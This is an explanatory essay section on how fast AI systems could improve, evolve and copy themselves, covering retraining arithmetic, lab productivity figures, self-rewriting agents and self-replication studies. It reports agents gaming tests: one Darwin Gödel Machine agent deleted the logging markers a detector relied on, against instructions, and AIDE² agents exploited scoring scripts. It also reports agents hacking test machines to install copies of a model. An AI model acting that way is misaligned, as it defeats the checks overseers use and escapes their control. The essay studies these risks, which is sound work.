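Automated tests are the least proven part. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective check, the company found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. That makes it useful as an extra check but inadequate on its own. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the central constraints on AI systems that improve themselves. Quicker tests may also be less accurate, as they were for the dairy breeders.

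The scenario *AI 2027* goes furthest in shortening the time between models. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it with others, discussed it month by month in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, the leading company's model never finishes training. The company updates the weights every day, using data that the previous day's version produced.

Daily updates, as described in *AI 2027*, would shorten the time between one set of weights and the next to a day, but they would not by themselves produce natural selection, because a single model that changes daily has no rival variants. Selection would begin if a company tried several updates each day and kept one, or if several continually updated models competed for users. Testing would also have to be faster, because a month-long evaluation would end with results for a model 30 versions out of date. *AI 2027*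 is a forecast written as a story, so it is a reason to consider daily updating but not evidence that it would work.

### Would retraining block an acceleration?

Davidson considered how the main training run would affect a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems do all AI research and improve AI software faster and faster. One objection to this idea is that every new generation needs months of training from scratch. Davidson concluded, with low confidence, that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

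He first estimated how many times AI software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. His rough estimate, based on past data on how quickly research gets harder, was five, but it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

With retraining, halving the time between models takes six doublings instead of five. After five doublings, research goes twice as fast, but the training run lasts as long as before. The developer then uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, which halves the length of the run. The extra doubling makes acceleration take about 20% longer.

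By this arithmetic, if a six-month cycle halves with every six doublings of efficiency, it takes 15 or 16 doublings to get down to a month and about 45 to get down to a day. Forty-five doublings is a 35-trillion-fold improvement. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700, which is fewer than ten doublings. So even on assumptions that lead to an explosion, retraining a leading model from scratch every day would require efficiency gains far beyond anything observed.

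Davidson also modelled a more sudden case in two spreadsheets. Both assume that AI systems take over research while training runs still last 100 days and software is already doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the first spreadsheet, improvements take effect at once. In the second, half the computing power is used to search for better algorithms and half to retrain the model continually. The table gives the time until capabilities become infinite in each spreadsheet. Infinity stands in for whatever limit capabilities would really reach.

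| Doublings needed before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time when the first run lasts 100 days, a far bigger delay than the 20% in the first analysis. How much retraining matters depends on whether automation arrives gradually or suddenly. In the first analysis, developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short when progress is fastest. In the spreadsheets, full automation arrives unexpectedly, while runs are still long.

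Davidson's analysis leaves out testing. Its cycle includes only software improvement and retraining, so it can keep halving. If each cycle also needed a month of testing that could not be shortened, it would never take less than a month, however many times software doubled. The analysis also assumes that a developer can halve training time when needed by splitting the work across enough chips. Davidson notes that retraining would slow progress much more if this proved impossible.

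He does allow for improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, better use of tools and cheaper ways of running a model. Most of these change the agent program, not the weights, so the training term does not apply to them.

### What the laboratories have measured

Nearly all the public figures on automated research come from the companies doing it, and most cover a single stage of the cycle. Coding has changed the most. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

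Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In March 2026 the company asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report had little value as evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

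People at Anthropic have to review the extra code Claude writes, and this review has already become a new bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the steps that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

In a second test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against assuming that a two-month training run could likewise be cut to 28 hours, because the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Experts have already spent months improving the code for a leading model's run. If that code uses its chips at half their maximum efficiency,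 as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better code can at most double its speed.

Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had gone wrong by taking a detour in a research session with Claude. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. The judge, a separate copy of Claude that could see how the session had turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

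Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

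Kirgis and colleagues, a mostly academic team, tested agents on research questions without giving them a score to optimize. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running models and further credit for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers, and who also coauthored the study, graded the results.

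The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

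Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. The larger uncertainty is how much open-ended research matters to the cycle. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, since developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, agents could shorten most of the research stage without producing original ideas. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much leading developers depend on open-ended research, and nobody outside those companies seems to know either.

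OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure counts running time, and an agent's eight hours may be worth more or less than a person's. The system still takes up supervisors' time, since in the preceding six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

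OpenAI has also introduced an internal score for this kind of work. According to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an overview on a Chinese news site, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The tasks include fixing research systems and running machine-learning experiments. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or the formula, so the score can't be converted into time saved.

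METR has since produced the most direct measurement of overall speed. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, describes METR's 11-week study, which drew on confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though it warned that this was uncertain. That would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause of the acceleration. It also judged that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training entirely by itself.

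This is stronger evidence than a poll of employees, but it measures improvement per year, not the length of a generation. If each generation brings the same improvement as before, a pace 1.9 times as fast shortens a six-month cycle to about 3.2 months. But the cycle may not have changed at all if each generation brings a larger improvement.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 28 October 2026 that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed, according to *2027* on the personal blog therandomarchivist. A remark to investors is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

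### Does each model speed up the next?

If each model speeds up the research behind its successor, the time between models could keep shrinking, whereas a one-off speed-up would shorten it only once. But research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, which works against this feedback loop.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, worked out how strong the loop must be to win. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. It requires three quantities to multiply to more than 1:

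return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research inputs grow. The paper assumes that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. It measures capability by scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, which makes the last quantity 6.5. The middle quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

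They compared this with the self-reported fourfold gain at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They think fourfold is very likely too high, which would put the true figure below 9%.

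They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger. The first conclusion depends on assuming threefold algorithmic progress a year. They also list an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a 9% effect would pass it. On the other hand, research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The published data are not enough to determine which correction matters more.

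Even when better AI greatly speeds up AI research, each improvement takes time to have that effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. If that delay is six months, improvements can feed back into research only twice a year.

### The limit set by computing power

The dispute over acceleration is largely about how much computing power would limit it. Even if AI systems supplied unlimited research labour, they would still need chips to run their experiments. OpenAI calls computing power a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, and Anthropic expects that it would largely determine the pace if AI systems built their own successors.

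Past progress in algorithms may also have depended on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, and illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training computation) × training computation

With 100 units of computation and an algorithm quality of 10, capability is 1,000. Raising the quality to 100 increases capability to 10,000. Raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more, because quality now exceeds computation. If the real relationship is similar, a burst of AI research on a fixed stock of chips would run out of useful discoveries.

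They also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale for another reason, which is that their growing computing power made such algorithms worth looking for. A developer short of chips might look for and find a different kind. Attempts to measure how easily labour can substitute for experiments have so far been inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing that past data are consistent with feedback from automated research overcoming diminishing returns. The world's AI computing capacity has also been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models earn money that pays for more chips. METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow progress over the following year. However, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at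 least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Computing power doesn't set a simple minimum on generation time. Chips that can complete one 60-day run could instead complete 60 one-day runs, each with a sixtieth of the computation. A shortage of chips therefore limits how much can change per generation more than it limits the number of generations. It most constrains the kind of progress that Davidson and Cunningham and colleagues discuss, where each model must be markedly more capable than the last. Small changes in behaviour, such as a tendency to flatter, need far less computation. Selecting among them still takes computation, because comparing 100 candidates a day means training and testing that many each day.

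Computing power also moves easily between models, so slowing work on one can free chips for others. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

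### Which cycle times the evidence supports

These ranges are judgements based on the evidence above, since no developer has published a full breakdown of a cycle.

| Kind of successor | Plausible cycle | What supports it | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model retrained from scratch | 3 to 6 months | Training runs of about three months in 2025; partial automation of research | That training runs have not become much longer |
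| Existing model with further training | 1 to 2 months | Recent gaps between releases; OpenAI's claim of weeks saved | That some close releases really are parent and child |
| Existing model with small updates | 1 to 14 days | Small training runs are quick | Reliable automated testing, and gains worth the cost of each round |

The first range could fall below three months if developers used more chips or more efficient algorithms to shorten the run instead of enlarging the model. Public data on training runs have been scarce since 2024, so some developers may already have done this. Fully automating research would not be enough by itself, because it removes only the research term.

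The last range rests mostly on assumptions, and the one about testing is the hardest to meet. No published result shows that automated tests can replace weeks of evaluation for a leading model. But a developer can also shorten testing by doing less of it, so daily generations could arrive before good automated tests do if competition leads a company to release updates without checking them properly.

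## How fast do self-rewriting agents evolve, and what do parallel copies add?

Even a small update to a model's weights takes hours, but an agent program can change as soon as someone saves an edited file. Two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently, because the code around the model determines which tools it can use and how many times it attempts a task.

If the model programs well enough, it can edit that code itself. Once test results determine which versions get edited again, the program meets all of Lewontin's conditions.

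### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. For a realistic AI system, such proofs are out of reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and overwrite files, and then repeats a cycle:

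1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher test scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many working offspring are less likely to.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
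3. The child attempts 10 software bugs from a benchmark called SWE-bench. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50, and the strongest agents attempt 140 more.
4. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

In the draw for parents, each agent has a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + working offspring)

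An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05, so the better agent is ten times as likely to reproduce. This advantage shrinks as the better agent produces offspring, and after nine, the two are roughly equally likely to reproduce.

After 80 new agents, the best one solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. In another run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained features that a human engineer might add, including the ability to view part of a file, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, retry when a fix came out empty, and use another model to choose the best of several attempts.

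Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. When the original agent made every edit, instead of agents editing themselves, the best score was still 39.0%. About 19 of the 30 points gained therefore didn't depend on agents becoming better at rewriting themselves. When the system kept only the latest working agent and no archive, the score reached only 23.0%. The archive helped because a lineage's scores sometimes fall before they improve. The best agent's ancestry includes two edits that lowered the score.

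Some of the inherited improvements still helped when the agent program ran on a different model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, though, the benefit nearly disappeared when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced o3-mini, the model used when scoring the agents there (35.6% before evolution and 36.8% after). So an agent program can pass on its traits independently of the model's weights, but how useful those traits are may depend on the weights.

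### How long a generation lasted

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced a new agent every 4.2 hours on average. The system worked on two agents at a time, so each one took around 8.4 hours to make and test.

No generation could be much shorter than eight hours, and the average was longer because an agent can stay in the archive for days before it becomes a parent. If every parent had just finished testing, the run would have had time for 40 generations. If the system had instead picked parents purely at random from the archive, which about 41 of the 80 new agents joined, an agent made near the end would have been only about four generations from the original, at a little over three days per generation. The system actually favours high scorers with few offspring, which should add generations to the lines of descent, so the average generation probably took between eight hours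 and three days.

The run cost about $22,000, or $275 per new agent. Testing an agent on the 60 tasks cost around $350, so testing the 41 agents that passed the first stage would account for roughly two-thirds of the total. Running the system all year at this pace would cost about $570,000, which is a lot for a university but very little for a leading AI company.

### A perfect score from deleting the evidence

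In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different goal, which was to produce agents that didn't falsely report using tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did this when its input became very long. For example, it would write a convincing report of running a set of tests that it hadn't run.

The detector relied on special markers that the agent's code added to the log each time the model used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool report, and the agent lost points.

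The 114th agent scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This left the detector with nothing to find, but the model could still invent tool reports. The 96th agent scored only 1.67 but made real progress, partly through code that deleted invented reports from the output.

The perfect score took two edits from the original agent, so a detector can fail within two generations, even when the run has produced more than a hundred agents by then. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's checking code from the agents, and found this kind of cheating more common when they didn't hide it. They could identify what had happened because the archive preserves every edit.

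### AIDE² and the comparison it allows

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues ran a similar loop with newer models in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Their system, AIDE², edits an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. The only parent at any time is the best agent so far, and a rewrite replaces it only if it scores higher on data that the agent never sees while it works.

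Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Each accepted rewrite became the parent of the next attempts, so the final agent was seven generations from the original. A generation lasted 27 hours on average.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | About 2 weeks | 8 days |
| New agents | 80 | 99 |
| Average time between new agents | 4.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
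| Agents that could become parents | About 41, plus the original | 7, plus the original |
| Time per generation | 8 hours to about 3 days | 27 hours |
| Change in main score | 20.0% to 50.0% | 0.703 to 0.778 |

The scores come from different tests, so only the times are comparable. Judging by the times, an agent program can currently go through a generation in roughly a day. At that pace, a variant with a 10% advantage takes over in about four months. Takeover is much quicker in AIDE² because it replaces the parent whenever a rewrite beats it.

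The best of three runs produced seven generations, while the other two accepted two and four rewrites. The pace did not pick up in the best run, which accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85.

The main run was self-rewriting only in a loose sense. An agent designed by the company's engineers and running on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the edits, while the agents it edited ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an evolved agent would be a better editor, using the agent from step 47 in three further runs and the human-designed one in three more. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The evolved agent's runs got close to their final grade in about half as many steps, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. The test doesn't yet clearly show that self-editing makes later generations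 come faster.

Cheating fell in this experiment, although the grade didn't measure it and the sample was small. On a separate set of programming tasks, the original agent exploited the scoring in 21 of 38 cases (55%) and the final agent in 12 (32%). One of the accepted edits repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test failed. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which edits reduced the cheating, although one added a reminder to every coding prompt that hidden data would decide the score. The 114th agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that the same kind of loop can also increase cheating.

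Other designs change how parents are chosen or how often edits happen. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a potential parent by how well its descendants perform. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools in the middle of a task. That could cut the time between edits to minutes, but the edits produce a new generation only if later agents start from the rewritten tools. Otherwise, the changes are lost when the task ends.

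### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution

In all of these systems, changes are directed rather than random. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a record of the parent's mistakes guides the next edit, so experience gained in one generation shapes the code of the next. This resembles Lamarck's theory that giraffes inherit the longer necks their parents developed by stretching. Lo and Zhao (2026) worked out how much time this kind of inheritance saves in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion to their simulation of helpful and selfish AI.

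In the model, each individual chooses action A or B. In each generation, the environment determines which one action succeeds, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. If A succeeds 60% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 60% of members choose A. A lineage in which everyone chose A would grow faster in most generations but die out the first time B succeeded.

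Any other mixture costs the lineage some growth. If A succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of the lineage chooses it, the average loss per generation is

growth lost = p × ln(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

Lo and Zhao then change the environment so that A's chance of success rises from 40% to 60%. This leaves all but one in 10,000 individuals with the wrong behaviour and a growth loss of about 0.08. The adaptation time is the number of generations until the whole population's loss falls to a small fraction of its starting value, such as 1%.

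The population can adapt in three ways. Under Darwinian evolution, no lineage's inherited behaviour changes, so the population adapts only as the rare well-adapted lineage outgrows the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining adaptation gap in each generation and passing on the result. Under agent-directed evolution, the agent first generates variants of itself, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator keeps the best variant, and the Lamarckian learning step follows.

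| Kind of evolution | Average generations until 1% of the loss remains |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants per generation | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best behaviour, so it falls to 1% of its original value once that lineage makes up about 90% of the population. The odds formula used for flattering chatbots and resistant viruses gives 141 generations to reach that point, close to the simulated 145. If no agent had started with the right behaviour, the Darwinian population would never have adapted, because the model has no mutation. Learning avoids the wait for a rare lineage to spread because the majority improves instead of dying out.

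Learning beats selection only if the share of the gap it closes in each generation exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the well-adapted lineage's initial growth advantage. In the example, that threshold is 7.8%, just below the assumed 10%. If learning closed only 5%, the Lamarckian population would take longer than the Darwinian one to reach a sufficiently strict target. Learning makes the two lineages more alike, which gradually removes the difference that selection acts on. Search, by contrast, always speeds up adaptation in the model because it adds to the learning.

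Part of the ranking follows directly from the model's assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always picks the best one. Real edits are less reliable, as nearly half the new agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine run could no longer edit code properly. The model is more useful for showing how large the differences can be and what happens when the evaluator is inaccurate.

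### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao prove that a faulty target doesn't slow the agent down. If the best behaviour is still to choose A 60% of the time, but the evaluator rewards agents for getting close to 50%, the agent approaches 50% as fast as it would otherwise have approached 60%. Generating more variants gets it there sooner. Its true growth loss falls from 0.081 to 0.020 and then stays there however long the search continues, even though the agent keeps improving by the evaluator's measure.

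In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error, because the few individuals that already choose A 60% of the time still outgrow everyone else, though now by only about 2% per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need about 460 generations to make up half the population, while the agent settles on the wrong behaviour within a few. A smaller error takes even longer to correct, about 1,800 generations if the evaluator is aimed at 55%.

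Even that slow rescue might not happen with real AI systems. It requires a well-behaved lineage to survive somewhere, but AIDE² works from a single parent. It also depends on the model defining the right behaviour as whatever makes a lineage grow fastest. Developers want AI systems to be honest, and honest systems won't necessarily leave the most copies.

Lo and Zhao cite the agent that removed the markers as an example of their theorem, but the theorem also assumes that nobody ever corrects the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues discovered the trick by reading the edits, so in practice the outcome depends on whether people check the edits and how soon.

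### How much do more copies add?

More copies let a developer compare more variants in each generation, but the benefit shrinks quickly. In Lo and Zhao's example, going from one variant to ten reduces the adaptation time from 6.2 generations to 3.9. Even with unlimited variants, adaptation would take three generations, because no variant can close more than half of the gap.

The same thing happens if the variants' merit follows a bell curve. The next table gives the expected merit of the best variant, in standard deviations above the average.

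| Variants compared | Expected merit of the best | Gain relative to 10 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

The gain per generation roughly doubles when a developer compares 1,000 variants instead of 10, but going from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about a third. Under the breeder's equation, halving the generation time doubles the yearly gain, provided each generation still gains as much. A developer who compares 10 variants would need to compare nearly 600 to double the yearly gain without shortening the generation time. To quadruple it, the developer could cut the generation time to a quarter or compare more than a billion variants.

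These figures assume that the test identifies the best variant. If the correlation between test scores and true merit is only 0.5, the top scorer out of a million will score 4.9 standard deviations above average, but its true merit will be only about 2.4 above. With 10 variants, the top score overstates merit by about 0.8 standard deviations. A larger search therefore finds better variants, but their scores overstate their merit by more.

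The table also assumes that the variants differ independently. Copies with the same weights and prompt tend to have similar ideas, so a thousand copies may be equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

When chips are scarce, several short generations usually beat one large one. Suppose a company can test 10 variants at once and has time for 100 batches. It could make 1,000 variants of one parent and keep the best, for a gain of 3.2 standard deviations. Or it could use the best variant from each batch as the next parent, gaining 1.5 standard deviations per batch with the same chips and total time. Gains that large would run out long before the hundredth batch, but their total would pass 3.2 standard deviations by the third.

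Copies can also make each generation shorter. An agent that has to attempt 60 test tasks finishes much sooner if 60 copies take one each, although the test still lasts as long as its slowest task. Whether a larger search saves time also depends on running the variants in parallel. Suppose that in Lo and Zhao's example the learning step takes one unit of time, and so does making and testing a variant. With one variant per generation, adapting takes about 12 units. With ten, it takes about 43 if the agent tries them one after another, because each generation then lasts 11 units, and about 8 if it tries them all at once.

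In biology, a useful mutation normally has to spread by descent, but one copy of an agent can send its findings to all the others within seconds. The others then don't have to repeat the work, and discoveries from different lines of work can combine within a single generation. Mistakes spread just as easily, and copies that have all read the same notes may stop exploring different ideas.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

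OpenAI used parallel copies on this scale in September 2026 to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million-dollar prize for the answer since 2000. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can break down, around 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

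If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they used 880,000 hours of running time, which would take a single agent a century. They produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on this problem, or 13 million each. Each agent therefore averaged roughly 41 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for a chatbot. The search was fast because so many agents worked at once, but it wasn't necessarily 10,000 times as fast as one agent, because many of them will have duplicated each other's work or followed ideas that failed. Nobody knows whether one agent would ever have found the proof.

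The agents also built on earlier results. OpenAI first assigned groups to different versions of the problem, some looking for a proof that the flow always stays smooth and others for a counterexample. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem on fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution as a starting point. Later it used its coding system, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on, including to the group that found the proof. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

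These handovers are the project's closest equivalent to generations, since later agents inherited earlier agents' findings. OpenAI mentions only a few of them and gives no total. The run may therefore have involved 10,000 agents but only a handful of rounds, and OpenAI's staff decided when to pass results on. The run is better evidence of what a very wide search can do than of how fast agents evolve.

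OpenAI executives put the cost of such a search in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The cost of running the unreleased model is unknown.

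The proof had not been independently verified when last checked. A successful Lean check shows that each step follows from the previous ones, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. TechSpot reported in September that mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed the paper. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the matter as settled, while Lo and Zhao still call the result a "proposed resolution" in their draft of 20 November.

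## How fast could AI systems copy themselves without people?

OpenAI's staff decided how many agents would work on the Navier–Stokes problem and ran them on machines the company had arranged. In autonomous replication, by contrast, an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. If each copy can do the same, the population can grow without anyone deciding that it should.

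To replicate in this way, a system needs access to another machine with enough computing power to run it. It then has to install its weights and agent program there and get them running. Finally, the copy has to keep running long enough to make copies of its own. *RepliBench*, a set of tests for this ability by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides the task in much the same way.

A person may still start the copying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people releasing a self-copying agent on purpose and an agent starting to copy itself on its own. Most tests tell the system to copy itself, so they measure its ability to do so but not whether it would choose to.

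### Copying to a machine the system can already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole self-replication process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each and counted an attempt as successful only if the copy ran separately from the original and could do everything the original could. Eleven of the systems succeeded.

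The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. The researchers stopped the largest models after two hours, so each successful copy those models made took less time than that.

They mainly used open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. A model such as GPT runs on its developer's servers, so an agent that copied only the program around the model would still depend on those servers. The developer could then stop the original and the copy together.

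OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tested their own models on parts of the self-replication task and concluded that the models could do few of the important parts. The Fudan systems succeeded with models that ranked well below the companies' models on public benchmarks. One possible reason is the agent program, which Pan and colleagues wrote and published. They complained that the companies had revealed too little about their own agent programs for anyone to repeat the tests.

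The Fudan systems copied themselves to a machine they had permission to use, inside a test environment on one physical server. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on an earlier paper by the group, points out that the system in that paper copied its weights and agent program and adjusted its approach after errors, but did not meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation.

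### Passing the parts without completing the whole

The UK government's AI Security Institute used RepliBench to test models separately on the component tasks of self-replication, with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. This standard is generous because, if the attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Black and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating.

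Scores on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues, who cite its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously during these tests.

High scores on the component tasks of self-replication are weak evidence that a model can complete the whole process. UK AISI argues that a model that can't do all of them probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes them all can. Suppose replication has four stages and a model completes each one 60% of the time. It would complete all four only 13% of the time, before accounting for a real company's defences.

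### A copy in under an hour

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research had AI agents break into deliberately vulnerable test machines and install working copies of an open-weight model on them. The table shows how often the main models succeeded. The last column leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the copying | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
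|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

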